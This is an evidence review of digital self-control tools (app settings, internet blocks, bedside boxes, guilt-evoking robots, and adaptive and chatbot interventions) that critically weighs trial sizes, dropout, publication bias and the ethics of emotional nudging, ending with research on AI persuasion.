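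In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned people to make the ten changes or only track their screen time, and analysed 70 of them. Daily use fell by 57 minutes in the first group and by 11 in the second. On a smartphone addiction questionnaire scored from 10 to 60, the first group improved by 5.5 points and the second by 0.6. The first group's sleep also improved, although the gap between the groups had narrowed by week six. Depression scores fell about equally in both groups. They had also fallen in the first study, so without a control group the researchers would probably have credited the nudges with the drop.

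Some features of the second study may exaggerate the effect. The researchers paid participants and dropped those who followed fewer than half of the changes. The two groups also started with different amounts of screen time, despite random assignment. Four weeks after the study period, though, participants were still following an average of 5.6 of the ten changes, down from 7.3. The researchers point out that several of the changes need doing only once. Instagram's notifications, for example, stay off until the person turns them back on, so keeping to that change doesn't take willpower every evening. The change people were least likely to keep up was leaving the phone at home. In the first study it was the grey screen, which worked well in Zimmermann and Sobolev's experiment.

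Participants chose their own mix of the ten changes, so the trial can't show which ones mattered. In an exploratory analysis, people who followed more of them cut their screen time more. This might mean that each change helps, or just that motivated people both follow instructions and use their phones less.

In a month-long randomised trial, an app blocked all internet access on 467 participants' phones for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could go online on a computer. Half had the block in the first two weeks and half in the second, so each group served as a comparison for the other. Phone use roughly halved during the block, then rose afterwards but stayed below its original level. Mental health, well-being and performance on a test of sustained attention all improved.

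In the same study, 91% of participants improved on at least one of those three outcomes, but about 88% would have done so if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall by chance. The average differences between the groups are much better evidence. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, so the average effect probably understates what the block does for someone who sticks to it. The low compliance also shows that most people, including those who sign up for a study like this, won't keep the block on that consistently.

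### Dropout and substitution

Many of these results describe only the people who kept using the app or setting. Suppose 100 people install an app that cuts phone use, and 40 are still using it at week six. If those 40 each save 30 minutes a day and the other 60 save nothing, a study of only the 40 will report an average saving of 30 minutes, but the average across all 100 is 12 minutes (40 × 30 ÷ 100).

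The 30-minute figure is relevant to someone who knows they will stick with the app, and the 12-minute figure to a university that is thinking of giving it to every student. Even the 30 minutes may be too high, because people who get nothing out of an app are more likely to delete it, which raises the average among those who remain. Researchers usually deal with this by analysing everyone in the group to which they were originally assigned, whether or not they used the tool. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis.

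In the Bangladeshi experiment, 16 of 33 students finished, and they saved 21 minutes a day. If the other 17 saved no time, the average saving across all 33 was about 10 minutes a day.

People who keep a tool installed may also stop noticing it. *Before You Scroll Again* describes an experiment by Shahu and colleagues in which smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect diminished over two weeks. This is one argument for tools that adapt to the user. Other tools try to keep people's attention with variety. Kovacs and colleagues built HabitLab, a browser extension with many interventions against time-wasting websites, and compared a fixed intervention with a rotating selection. Rotation cut more time on the target sites, but more people uninstalled the extension. Adding a short explanation of why the interventions kept changing halved the rate at which people left.

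Tools that let people set their own limits can also work as designed without changing phone use, because the limits may be too high or too low. Someone who sets a three-hour limit on an app they use for two hours will never see a reminder, and someone who sets a ten-minute limit may delete the tool within a week.

A person locked out of Instagram on their phone can open it on a laptop, and a phone log would show only the drop in phone use. The McGill researchers asked participants what they had done with any extra free time. About half mentioned studying or work, 26% hobbies and similar activities, 21% friends and family, and 13% computers. Participants may have wanted to give a good account of themselves in the interviews, so switching to another device could be more common than these answers suggest.

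The strongest test of substitution is another HabitLab experiment by Kovacs and colleagues. They varied how often the tool intervened on a site the user wanted to use less, and measured time on other sites and apps. Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023), in *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools*, list it as one of the largest and longest studies in the field, with 2,654 users over 132 days. When interventions on one site became more frequent, time on other sites and apps stayed the same or fell, and there was no sign of a shift between browser and phone. This is reassuring, but HabitLab's users had volunteered to waste less time, and a teenager whose parents have locked her phone has more reason to look for another screen.

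If substitution does happen, it lowers the average saving, as dropout does. In the invented example, if each of the 40 remaining users spent 10 of their 30 saved minutes on a laptop, the saving per installer would fall from 12 minutes to 8.

### Pooled estimates and missing studies

Monge Roffarello and De Russis, the main source for an average effect across tools, reviewed 62 papers and pooled seven studies that had logged or reported time before and during the use of a tool. They found a Hedges' g of 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.68. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In Vu and Tagliabue's small sample, people's estimates of their daily phone time had a standard deviation of about 100 minutes. With that spread, 0.47 would amount to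 about 47 minutes a day.

The true figure is probably lower. All seven comparisons set people's use with the tool against their own earlier use. Where a study had a control group, the reviewers left it out so that every study would be treated alike. In the McGill trial, people with only screen-time tracking still cut their use by 11 minutes a day, and a before-and-after comparison would count a drop like that as an effect of the tool. When a paper had tested several versions of a tool, the reviewers used only the best-performing one. They did lower the estimate by removing two studies with extremely large effects.

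The studies were also small. The paper gives a total of 255 participants, though the seven samples in its results add up to 232, and the smallest had 15 people. The average is perhaps less useful than the range in which the reviewers would expect a new tool's effect to fall, which runs from 0.03 (practically nothing) to 0.91 (a large effect).

The typical study that Monge Roffarello and De Russis reviewed lasted three weeks and had 36 participants, most often students. Only 7 of the 35 studies compared people who had a tool with people who had none, and only four kept monitoring participants after removing the tool. The reviewers worry that researchers who expect their own tool to work will read too much into a before-and-after change.

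*A Meta-analysis of Interventions for Problematic Smartphone and Social Media Usage* (Pham, Zimmermann and Somasundaram, 2025) examines which interventions work best and for whom, which an average can't show. It compares interventions ranging from setting a goal to nudges that change how choices are presented. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives no pooled estimate, so it can't yet confirm or correct the 0.47.

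Publication bias is another problem. Studies with clear positive results are more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, so an average of published results will be too high. Researchers check for this by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, and if those with small or negative effects are missing, some have probably gone unpublished. Monge Roffarello and De Russis found their plot fairly symmetrical and concluded that they could rule out publication bias. That seems too confident, because a plot of seven studies can look symmetrical by luck, and statisticians usually advise against relying on such tests with fewer than ten.

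Researchers who study nudges more generally have argued sharply about this. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 400 effects of nudges on behaviour in areas such as food, health and money, and found an average of 0.43, close to the figure for phone tools. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for missing studies, and the average fell to 0.04. They concluded there was no evidence that nudges work on average.

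Mertens and colleagues had found signs of publication bias themselves. They mainly replied that nudges vary so much that a single average is a poor guide to any of them. Maier and colleagues partly agree, since they also found a lot of variation and accept that some nudges may work. The remaining dispute is over how far to trust the correction for publication bias, because every such method relies on assumptions about unseen studies.

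Few of those studies involved phones, so the dispute doesn't show that One Sec or a grey screen is useless. Randomised trials of Wellspent, the limit tool and the McGill settings found reductions of 22 to 46 minutes a day. Publication bias could still affect which trials we hear about. But the limit trial had around 2,000 participants, so its 22-minute effect is unlikely to be a fluke, and the trial would probably have been published whatever the result. It seems sensible to give it more weight than the seven small studies combined.

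Reviews of clinical treatment report far larger effects, which people sometimes wrongly quote as if they applied to apps. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Internet, Smartphone, and Gaming Addictions* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 meta-analyses of treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, counselling and exercise. The average effect was 1.44, or 1.09 after a correction for publication bias, and for smartphone addiction alone it was 0.80. These are changes in addiction questionnaire scores among people with addictive or excessive use, not changes in time spent on the phone. Therapy also involves a course of treatment, often with a therapist, whereas an app may only show a pop-up.

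The clinical evidence is also weaker than it appears from the numbers. Zhang and colleagues rated 25 of the 29 meta-analyses as critically low in quality. Comparisons with people who got no treatment showed effects about twice as large as other comparisons did. *Interventions for Digital Addiction* (2025), which combined five meta-analyses, rated the evidence as weak for 19 of 21 effects and found no effect for the other two.

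Researchers know least about the tools that most people have. Yap and colleagues reviewed 70 interventions for young people and classed 18 as widely adopted but unevaluated, including platforms' own control tools and stand-alone apps for limits and blocking. They put apps that add a pause among the nine interventions that are ready to scale up, but warn that there is little evidence on these beyond three months. Few studies of any kind of intervention follow people for more than six months, and those that do often find that the effects have shrunk. Yap and colleagues want funders to pay for independent studies of the popular tools, and note that the companies may have commercial reasons to resist.

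## What do robots and other physical devices add?

An app runs on the phone that people are trying to put down, while a box, an attachment or a robot can work from outside it. A robot may also benefit from the way people respond to things that move and seem to have moods. Whether this makes much difference to phone use is mostly unknown. The trials are even smaller than those of apps, typically with seven to ten people using a device for between twenty minutes and a week, and some of the robots exist only as designs.

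### Putting the phone out of reach

In *Think Inside the Box*, Haliburton, Lammel and colleagues (2022) tested a wooden bedside box where people put their phones at night. A hole let the charging cable through, and a second phone on top ran only an alarm and the study's questions, so nobody needed their own phone to wake up. The box had a sliding lid with no lock, so people could open it at any time. It was meant to give them a moment to think about whether they wanted the phone. In an earlier survey of 71 people, 79% said they used their phone after going to bed if it was on the nightstand.

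Ten people aged 24 to 32 used the box for a week and kept answering questions for a week after they gave it back. Five had started with high scores on a questionnaire about absent-minded phone use, and five with low scores. The high scorers improved and were still doing better a week after returning the box, while the low scorers did not change. The researchers interpret this to mean that the box helps only people with the problem, and they may be right. But people who start with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway, and with five high scorers and no control group, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

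During the week with the box, people reported more worry about missing something, more restlessness when they put the phone away and a stronger impulse to check it on waking than in the week afterwards. The study collected no daily answers before the box arrived, so some of the difference may come from people settling down as the study went on. The statistical tests also seem to treat 35 daily answers from five people as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. People were more positive in the interviews. One left the phone in the box for the first hour of the morning, and another said the lid didn't need to close tightly for the phone to feel out of reach.

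A lock is a firmer barrier, but it can also frustrate people for practical reasons. IEEE Transmitter (2026) describes a small study of a "mindfulness" box in which people tended to lock up their phones for 36 to 216 minutes. They became more aware of their habits, but some were annoyed when they needed the phone for work or an urgent message.

Keeping a phone out of reach may reduce its use without freeing up any time. Heitmayer, who made the camera recordings of phone use in London, later ran an experiment with 22 people aged 22 to 31. According to Popular Science's *Sorry, hiding your phone won’t stop your procrastination*, they each worked for two five-hour sessions in a private, soundproof room. In one session, their phones were out of immediate reach. Neuroscience News' *Why Simply Putting Away Your Phone Won’t Help You Focus* reports that people used their phones less in that session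 but moved their non-work activities to the computer, and the total time they spent on work and leisure stayed the same.

HabitLab's users did not switch to other sites in this way, but they had chosen to install the tool. Heitmayer's participants simply had their phones moved away from them, and they had a computer open in front of them all day. If the problem is an easy substitute, a box beside the bed might work better than moving the phone across an office, provided there is no laptop within reach.

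### Devices that react

An embodied agent is a physical object or robot that senses a person's behaviour and responds with movement, light, sound or touch, whereas a box does the same thing whatever its owner is doing. In *FocuShift*, Dong, Sathya and Nakagaki (2026) built a simple agent that clips magnetically to a phone case. The user marks the apps they find distracting. After one minute in any of these apps, and every ten minutes after that, a motor swings a flap out to 50 degrees and closes it again. It repeats this ten times in 40 seconds, making the phone awkward to hold during that time.

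In a work-in-progress study by Dong and colleagues, eight people with an average age of about 24 spent 24 hours without the device and 24 hours with it. The researchers report that screen time fell significantly, and that participants became more aware of their habits and turned to more meaningful activities. But the device is bulky, and the researchers expected bulk alone to reduce phone use. The study compared the device only with a bare phone, so it can't show how much the movement contributed. A single day is also too short for the novelty to wear off.

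While FocuShift makes the phone uncomfortable to use, Palmo, a desk robot for teenagers doing homework, tries to provoke an emotional response when they pick the phone up. Karat, Levy and colleagues designed it as a student project (*Palmo*, 2025). When the teenager lays the phone on the robot's platform, the robot moves gently up and down, like a bow. The designers want this to stand for a contract between the two. Palmo stays still while the phone is left in place. When an infrared sensor detects a hand reaching for the phone, motors shake the robot from side to side. If the student takes the phone anyway, a light sensor detects the change in brightness and the robot collapses, "as if Palmo has been hurt".

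Palmo doesn't block the phone, so users can still choose to pick it up. Its makers want it to build self-regulation, but they describe no test with users. A teenager might leave the phone where it is, or might lift it several times to watch the robot fall over.

*LockDoll* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) describes an object for groups that can ask someone to stop using their phone, so that a companion doesn't have to. The work began with an online survey of 59 people in Korea. About a third were usually reluctant to ask a companion to stop using a phone, mostly because they feared a quarrel or hurt feelings. Another quarter said it depended on the situation, for instance on whether the other person was their boss. People who were asked to stop often felt apologetic, and many had not noticed how long they had been on the phone, but some admitted that the request made them angry.

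LockDoll is a 3D-printed cat that stands in the room, for example on a table. When its motion sensors detect that people have gathered, it waves its paw until they link their phones to it with a PIN. An app then monitors phone use. If someone is on their phone for more than five minutes, the cat's lamp goes on. If they carry on, the cat waves its paw. Once they stop, the lamp goes off and the paw stays still. The designers label these three states "uncomfortable", "angry" and "happy".

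Seven people in two groups of friends tried LockDoll for about 20 minutes, one group during a research meeting and the other while talking about their daily lives. All of them liked it. One became more careful because "I didn't want to make LockDoll angry at me", and another was grateful that the cat did a job they found difficult. But with a five-minute threshold, the cat can't have reacted often in a 20-minute conversation, and the researchers didn't compare phone use with and without it. The pilot shows that people found the idea appealing for 20 minutes, but not that a family would still put their phones down for it months after buying it.

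The pilot turned up some useful complaints. People sometimes need to look something up for the conversation, and LockDoll would treat that as a distraction. One participant wanted it to distinguish between apps. Another wanted to see who had set it off, but others thought that would be embarrassing. The designers considered letting people stroke the cat to get permission, like a snooze button. A guest who links their phone only because everyone else at the table has may not really have consented.

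### Robots that are mostly proposals

Other phone robots have even less evidence behind them. ORBO is a phone companion whose eyes show curiosity, joy, sadness, sleepiness or anger in response to the phone's status and what the user is doing. Its designers demonstrated prototypes in several scenarios, including overuse, companionship and entertainment. However, a charming companion may give people another reason to look at their phones.

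Kimura, Hirano and Tanaka (2023), in *Development of a Wearable Robot that Moves on the Arm*, propose a robot that travels along the user's arm and squeezes it after a long spell on the phone. They have tested in a virtual environment whether the robot can work out where it is on the arm, but not whether a squeeze makes people put the phone down. Ikeda and Sasao (2024), in *HugBot*, and Wang, Chen and Hu (2023), in *Labo is Watching You*, presented robots designed to persuade people away from their phones, in conference papers of four and three pages. Papers that short can introduce a design but have little room to report a trial that could show a lasting effect.

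People can run the harshest robot at home. *Get off your phone!* is an app for Reachy Mini, a robot with an animated head. It uses a camera and image recognition to spot a phone in the user's hand, and then the robot scolds them. Users can choose from nine personalities, including an angry boss, a polite butler and a "Disappointed Parent" advertised with the phrase "Maximum guilt". The remarks escalate with each pickup, but there is an optional praise mode. The app is at least half a joke, and its makers offer no evaluation, but it shows how easy it now is to build a machine that scolds people for using their phones.

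### Does a body make people comply?

The main argument for a robot over an app is that people take advice more seriously from something that is physically present. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed 39 studies of social robots that promote healthy behaviour, cite experiments in which people were more likely to comply with a robot than with an agent that had no body. But only three of the 39 studies compared a robot with something on a screen (a virtual agent, a text display and a set of videos). Nineteen compared different robot designs with each other, eight had no comparison group, and the other nine could show at most that a robot was better than nothing, or how it compared with a human.

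None of the 39 studies is about phones. Twenty-two promote physical activity, nine concern eating or drinking, and the rest cover things like medication and hand sanitiser. Exercise suits robots particularly well because a robot can demonstrate an arm exercise for the user to copy, as robots did in 13 of the studies, and a demonstration in the room is more realistic than one on a screen. A robot can't usefully demonstrate leaving a phone alone, so a phone robot would have to rely on its social presence, which has the least evidence behind it.

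Most of the studies were also very short. In 25 of them, people met the robot only once, so Xu and colleagues can't say how much of the effect came from the robot's novelty. The longest involved 119 sessions over three to six months in a rehabilitation centre. The reviewers excluded student design papers, late-breaking reports and works in progress. The same rules would exclude Palmo, LockDoll and FocuShift from a review of phone robots.

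A robot might have an advantage over a pop-up that people learn to swipe away if it becomes more persuasive as they get to know it. An experiment with 135 people tested robots that urged them to stand up. Repeated sessions did not strengthen people's relationship with the robot. Those who felt more attached to it did respond more actively to some of its persuasive strategies, but the attachment may not have caused this, because people who warm to a robot quickly may also tend to do as they are asked.

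The closest thing to direct evidence on phones comes from public places. Researchers studied how a security guard approaches people and found that the guard walked a little faster to tell someone off than for a friendly purpose (1.3 metres per second against 1.1) and took a slight shortcut at the end. They then programmed a robot to approach people who were using their phones while walking. Significantly more people complied when the robot moved like a guard about to tell someone off. An app can't walk up to someone, so the robot's body added something here. But putting a phone away until a robot has passed is not a change of habit.

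In another field experiment, a digital sign in Japan also discouraged pedestrians from using their phones. It challenged them to do some "beauty walking" and then showed them an animated fashion model, who walked well if they had left their phones alone and badly if they hadn't. Nobody has compared the sign with the robot. People may also walk past a machine, a problem that Schneider, Liu and colleagues (2022) raise in *Stop Ignoring Me!* about robots that admonish people in public.

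### Praise, scolding and sadness

Palmo, LockDoll and the Reachy Mini app all rely on disapproval, which researchers have rarely tested in robots. Twenty of the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed used praise, and only two used criticism. One robot asked people doing squats, "Can you even make it?", and another scolded squash players for bad shots. Xu and colleagues take the squat study as a sign that negative feedback can motivate people, and they want more research on it. They also count negative feedback among the strategies that could do the most harm, and cite Fogg's warning that products with stronger social cues "win bigger or lose bigger".

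Generalizing from squats to phone use is a stretch. Someone exercising has already agreed to make an effort for a few minutes and may accept a taunt as part of the game, but a robot on a desk could taunt someone about their phone use every evening for months. Reactance theory suggests that people would resist this, especially if somebody else put the robot there.

Looking sad may persuade people better than scolding them, and it doesn't seem to require a physical robot. Harada, in *Persuasive Technology for Habit Improvement*, describes a mixed-reality experiment in which a virtual four-legged pet prompted people to throw away rubbish. People were more likely to do so when the pet looked sad, whereas they thought a happy-looking pet wanted to play. Harada used a virtual pet because earlier experiments had found real pet robots too noisy and too slow to be persuasive.

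### What users asked for

Lalwani and Salam (2025), in *Ethically-Aware Participatory Design of a Productivity Social Robot for College Students*, asked students what kind of robot would help them work. They interviewed 32 undergraduates who had rated their own productivity as middling or worse, half of whom had scores suggesting ADHD on a screening questionnaire. Nine of them then designed robots in a three-hour workshop. The most common complaint was procrastination, often on social media.

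The students wanted a small, portable robot with a screen and a friendly but assertive manner. They disliked childlike robots, whose advice they would take less seriously, and found very human faces unsettling. This counts against cute robots as work companions, although LockDoll's participants, who were a few years older, praised its cuteness. Cuteness is less of a problem in a toy cat used among friends than in a robot that someone is supposed to obey while writing an essay.

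The design teams disagreed about how much the robot should interfere. One team designed Roberto, which would watch for distraction through a camera, give a gentle warning, and set off a vibrating alarm if the student carried on. A team of students with ADHD wanted a robot that waited for the user to speak first, since a chatty one would itself be distracting. In the interviews, many students worried about their independence and privacy. One said the robot should not suggest tasks unless asked. Lalwani and Salam recommend giving users a manual on/off switch and storing none of their data.

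Some of these wishes conflict. A robot that stores nothing can't notice that someone's phone use is rising week by week, and one that never speaks first can't interrupt an hour of scrolling. People who want help with self-control want the tool to overrule them sometimes but also want to stay in charge, and a robot doesn't resolve that conflict any better than an app does.

The nine workshop participants rated their likelihood of using such a robot at 3.7 out of 5. They were probably more enthusiastic than most students, because Lalwani and Salam excluded people who didn't use technology to be productive. In the interviews, some students expected a robot to be expensive and a nuisance to carry around campus, and thought phone apps were more practical.

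In *FocusBuddy*, Ouf and Hussein (2026) ran into the same objection with a real prototype. Their first design was a small bear with a screen, lights and speakers that would sit beside the monitor and remind people to take breaks. Testers called a toy on a work desk unprofessional and resented having another object to carry. They accepted the companion once it became a sleeve for the water bottle they already carried, with a tiny display that shows a virtual cat. Plain reminders had seemed too easy to ignore, so the cat gets hungry if its owner hasn't drunk anything for 30 minutes and bored if they haven't moved for an hour. Owners lose points for ignoring the cat, and it dies if the points run out.

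Twenty undergraduates had the sleeve for two weeks. It targets sitting and drinking rather than phone use, but it relies on the same emotional pull as Palmo. The median student's longest time sitting without a break fell from 162.5 minutes to 90. This is weak evidence because there was no control group and students estimated both their old and new habits in one interview at the end.

Their comments about the cat are more useful. One student said, "I was helping it by helping myself." Another saw the sad cat as "a reprimand" on stressful days and avoided looking at it. A third took breaks mostly out of guilt, and noticed that missing one prompt did more visible harm to the cat than one good deed repaired. Eight of the twenty complained that prompts came at bad moments, such as during a presentation, when the only quick way to dismiss them was a Skip button that made the cat sad. Ouf and Hussein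 call the imbalance between harm and repair a design error, and want a pet that recovers quickly.

### Pressure from something that can't be hurt

A person who puts the phone away because a friend is hurt is responding to a real feeling, but Palmo feels nothing when it collapses. One can object that such a robot exploits people's concern for others by directing it at motors and a light sensor. Users who believe that the robot minds are mistaken, and those who don't may be affected anyway, in which case knowing the truth doesn't protect them. LockDoll's participants were mostly graduate students who knew that it was made of plastic, and one still felt a need to soothe it as quickly as possible.

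One reply to the charge of lying is that pretending is not the same as deceiving. People cry at films, and users of Forest look after a virtual tree without thinking that it suffers. Somebody who buys a robot like Palmo for themselves has chosen to play along because they think it will help. This is a good reply, but it doesn't deal with the emotional pressure. The students with the FocusBuddy cat knew it was a pattern of 25 lights, and some still felt guilty enough to avoid it. The reply is also weaker for a teenager whose parents have put the robot on the desk.

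Another reply is that the feelings are sometimes real, and the robot only passes them on. One LockDoll participant put the phone down because they felt that using it "made others uncomfortable". The friends at the table may well have been annoyed, and LockDoll spared them an awkward conversation. This defence doesn't apply to Palmo, which a student uses alone. It doesn't always apply to LockDoll either, because the lamp goes on after five minutes whether or not anyone minds.

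In *Robotic Nudges* (2015), Jason Borenstein and Ron Arkin ask whether companion robots should be allowed to nudge people towards being more ethical, using John Rawls's principles of justice as their example. They regard some nudges as fairly innocuous when they mainly benefit the people being steered, even if those people are not fully aware of them. But companies also use nudges to sell expensive products, and Borenstein and Arkin think that anything so subtle and powerful is an obvious source of ethical concern.

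A companion robot can also influence its owner through attachment. Arkin, who worked with Sony on the robot dog Aibo, told Inverse that the project aimed for a robot that displayed emotion and picked up on its owner's, so that a strong bond could develop. In later work, Borenstein and Arkin call it more controversial for a robot to nudge people for the good of society than for their own good. By that standard, it is easier to justify Palmo helping a student who bought it to get through her homework than LockDoll prompting a guest to put away a phone for the sake of the other people there. The distinction doesn't settle how much a robot may use guilt, even for its owner's benefit.

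Defenders of nudges often respond to worries about autonomy by calling for transparency, so that people can see the influence and resist it. Calboli (2022) argues that robots raise transparency problems of their own, which researchers have neglected. Transparency is difficult with a robot like Palmo. A teenager would see it collapse but might not realise that the designers chose the collapse because it looks like an injury. A cute appearance may make the influence even harder to notice, and some critics consider cuteness itself a dark pattern.

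A robot could also nudge people without hurting them. *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019) proposes robots that nudge people to practise mental exercises, which would build their capacity to behave better over time. Applied to phones, this might mean a robot that prompts someone to notice the urge to check and wait a minute. If the exercises worked, the benefit could continue after the person stopped using the robot. But the framework is theoretical and no trial has tested it, and the paper has to address the objection that cheaper methods are available.

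Three of FocusBuddy's users independently suggested letting people keep the reminders but switch off the cat's moods, or choose a neutral style. Ouf and Hussein plan to compare the cat with a neutral reminder in their next trial, using logged behaviour instead of recall. If the neutral version works as well, there will be little reason to make users feel guilty.

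## What changes when the tool adapts to its user or talks back?

Most of the tools described so far follow fixed rules. FocuShift's flap opens after one minute in a distracting app, whether its owner is scrolling idly or answering a friend in trouble. An adaptive tool uses data about its user to choose a better moment to interrupt. Other tools use a language model to write a message that fits the situation or to hold a conversation. In early trials, people accepted these interruptions more readily than random or fixed ones, but there is little evidence that the interruptions greatly reduced the time people spent on their phones.

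### How Time2Stop chooses its moment

Health researchers call this kind of tool a just-in-time adaptive intervention. It should reach people when they are vulnerable (about to do something they would rather not) and receptive (willing and able to act on a prompt). *Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for Android phones.

Users choose the apps they want help with. For two weeks, the phone asks them whether they are overusing these apps, when they open or leave one and every ten minutes in between. It also records how long they keep the phone unlocked, how much they scroll, where they are, whether they are moving, how bright the room is and how many Bluetooth devices are nearby. A machine-learning model then looks for patterns that go with the answer "yes". For one person, the pattern might be lying at home late at night.

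After that, the phone sends its latest data to a server whenever the user opens a chosen app, and every five minutes while they stay in it. If the model predicts overuse, a window covers the app, usually within three seconds. Users must type 12 random digits to continue or tap a button to leave. The window also names up to three kinds of data behind the prediction, such as "location", and asks whether they agree that they shouldn't be using the app now. Every night the system retrains each person's model on these answers, giving the most recent days up to twice the weight of older ones.

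The predictions were far from perfect. The best model had an F1 score of 66.7% in a test on the answers from the first two weeks. F1 combines the share of overuse that a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

### What better timing achieved

The trial lasted eight weeks, with interruptions only in the last four. Each day, participants got one of four versions: interruptions timed at random, by a model that never updated, by a model that updated nightly, or by the updating model with explanations added. The window was otherwise the same in all four. The analysis included 71 of the 127 people who attended the introductory session. All 71 were aged 18 to 27 and had scored high on a smartphone addiction questionnaire.

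Participants agreed with the updating models' interruptions about a third more often than with the fixed model's, and they left the app 29% more often than when the interruptions came at random. But their phone use changed much less. They opened the chosen apps about 95 times a day in the week before the interruptions began. The updating model without explanations cut this by 9 or 10% (the paper gives both figures), and random timing cut it by 7%.

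Time in the apps, initially 214 minutes a day, fell by roughly 22 minutes with that model and 14 with random timing, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The model's advantage over random timing was around seven minutes a day, which could easily be chance. The versions also changed from day to day, so the trial can't show whether any of them had a lasting effect.

Participants agreed with the system's interruptions 54% more often when it explained them, even though the version with explanations used the same model as the version without, so its predictions were no better. Orzikulova and colleagues think the explanations helped people recognise their overuse. The explanations may also have persuaded some people to agree. That would be a problem for a system that learns from its users' answers, because it would be training on opinions it had helped to produce.

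Another objection to tools like Time2Stop comes from Zheng and Choe. A tool that predicts only whether people want to stop will also interrupt those who are about to stop anyway, and may provoke reactance. They would rather predict both the wish to stop and how much longer the session will last, and intervene more strongly when people want to stop but are likely to continue for a long time. Their models predicted the wish to stop best from a person's own data, but predicted session length better when they also used other people's data. Zheng and Choe have not yet tested an intervention based on these predictions.

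### Messages for the occasion

Time2Stop varies when it intervenes but always sets the same typing task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried varying the message in *MindShift*. They first ran a five-day study in which a researcher wrote to 12 people who believed the messages came from a chatbot. From this and interviews with ten others, they concluded that habitual phone use often starts from boredom, stress or inertia, meaning reluctance to move on to the next activity.

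When MindShift users open an app they have blacklisted, the phone asks whether they are doing it out of habit, for a purpose or to relax. If they answer "habit", it asks whether they are in the middle of something and whether they feel stressed or bored. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then writes a short message using these answers, the time, the place, recent phone use and the goals the user entered at the start. The message might sympathise, offer comfort, mention a goal or suggest another activity. One sample message for a stressed student reads, "You're unstoppable, even at 00:36 AM!" If the user stays in the app, a new message appears every two minutes, up to a total of four.

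In a five-week trial of MindShift, 25 people, mostly students, spent the first week only answering the question about their purpose. They then spent two weeks with the full version and two with a simpler one that ignored their mental state, in varying order. People quit 45.1% of habitual sessions with MindShift, 38.5% with the simpler version and 12.7% with the question alone. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance, although MindShift did significantly better when the researchers counted only people's responses to the messages. MindShift also gave people more opportunities to quit than the question did, but it was still well ahead after a single message.

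Time in the blacklisted apps fell by about seven minutes a day, from 1.23 hours to 1.11, which was only marginally significant. People opened the apps 12% less often, which was not significant, although the paper's introduction describes it as significant. Openings that people described as habitual fell by 77%, but some of that drop may be a change in their answers. Answering "habit" had no consequence in the first week, but later it triggered a series of messages that people could avoid by choosing "relax".

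Participants' scores on an addiction questionnaire improved too, and one was sad when the pop-ups ended. Others called the messages "a bit stiff and templated", and one wanted harsher wording. Wu and colleagues warn that reminding people of their goals could do harm if those goals are causing their stress.

### A chatbot that asks why

*StayFocused* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot with simpler alternatives. The app lets people set a period, usually 25 minutes, to stay off their phone. Thirty-six students each used one of three versions for three weeks. When they tried to end a session early, the plain timer only asked them to confirm. Another version asked written questions, such as why they wanted to check their phone, and the third asked similar questions in a conversation with "Alan", a GPT-3 chatbot.

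People who tried to leave went back to their session 40% of the time with the plain timer, 57% with the written questions and 75% with Alan, the chatbot. But Alan's users also tried to leave about twice as often as those with the timer, and all three groups completed 82 or 83% of their sessions. People with the questions or the chatbot who went back did so without answering anything 97% of the time. Seeing a question may have been enough to change their minds, in which case the conversation added little.

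Average screen time, in minutes a day, gives a different ranking:

| Version | Week before | Three weeks of use | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain timer | 514 | 423 | 493 |
| Written questions | 595 | 546 | 557 |
| Chatbot | 571 | 509 | 489 |

Only the timer group cut its screen time significantly, and most of that reduction disappeared within a week. The chatbot group's screen time kept falling after the app was gone, which would be the more valuable result if it held up. But that fall was not statistically significant, and the group's figures come from ten people whose phone use varied a lot. Another 13 people had dropped out.

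Some participants felt that Alan was proud of them, and one said it was like talking to a person "who wants to see me grow and succeed". Others found it "stubborn" because it kept urging them to focus when they were exhausted or needed their phones. Several lost interest after about a week.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old. A current model would probably repeat itself less and follow the situation better, which might address some of these complaints, but a new trial would be needed to find out whether it also reduced phone use. Some newer research, including Zheng and Choe's work, focuses on prediction instead. *Before You Scroll Again* combines phone data with wearable sensors to predict which social media sessions people will regret. According to the paper, nobody has tested whether body signals could trigger help before such a session begins.

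### What research on AI persuasion adds

Language models have become very persuasive, at least about politics. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A chatbot may not have the same influence in everyday life.

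Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 people. The experiment tested views on universal basic income, not phone habits. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their position whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, that comes to about 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

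The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade its users, and 40% of them never saw its message. A tool like MindShift doesn't have this problem, because it appears whenever someone opens a blacklisted app. Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a self-control tool that hid its purpose might drive people away.

The open conversation worked even though people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, which suggests that a phone tool can work without hiding anything. But the study measured opinions immediately after the conversation. Most people who install a self-control app already think they should use their phones less, but have trouble acting on that opinion.

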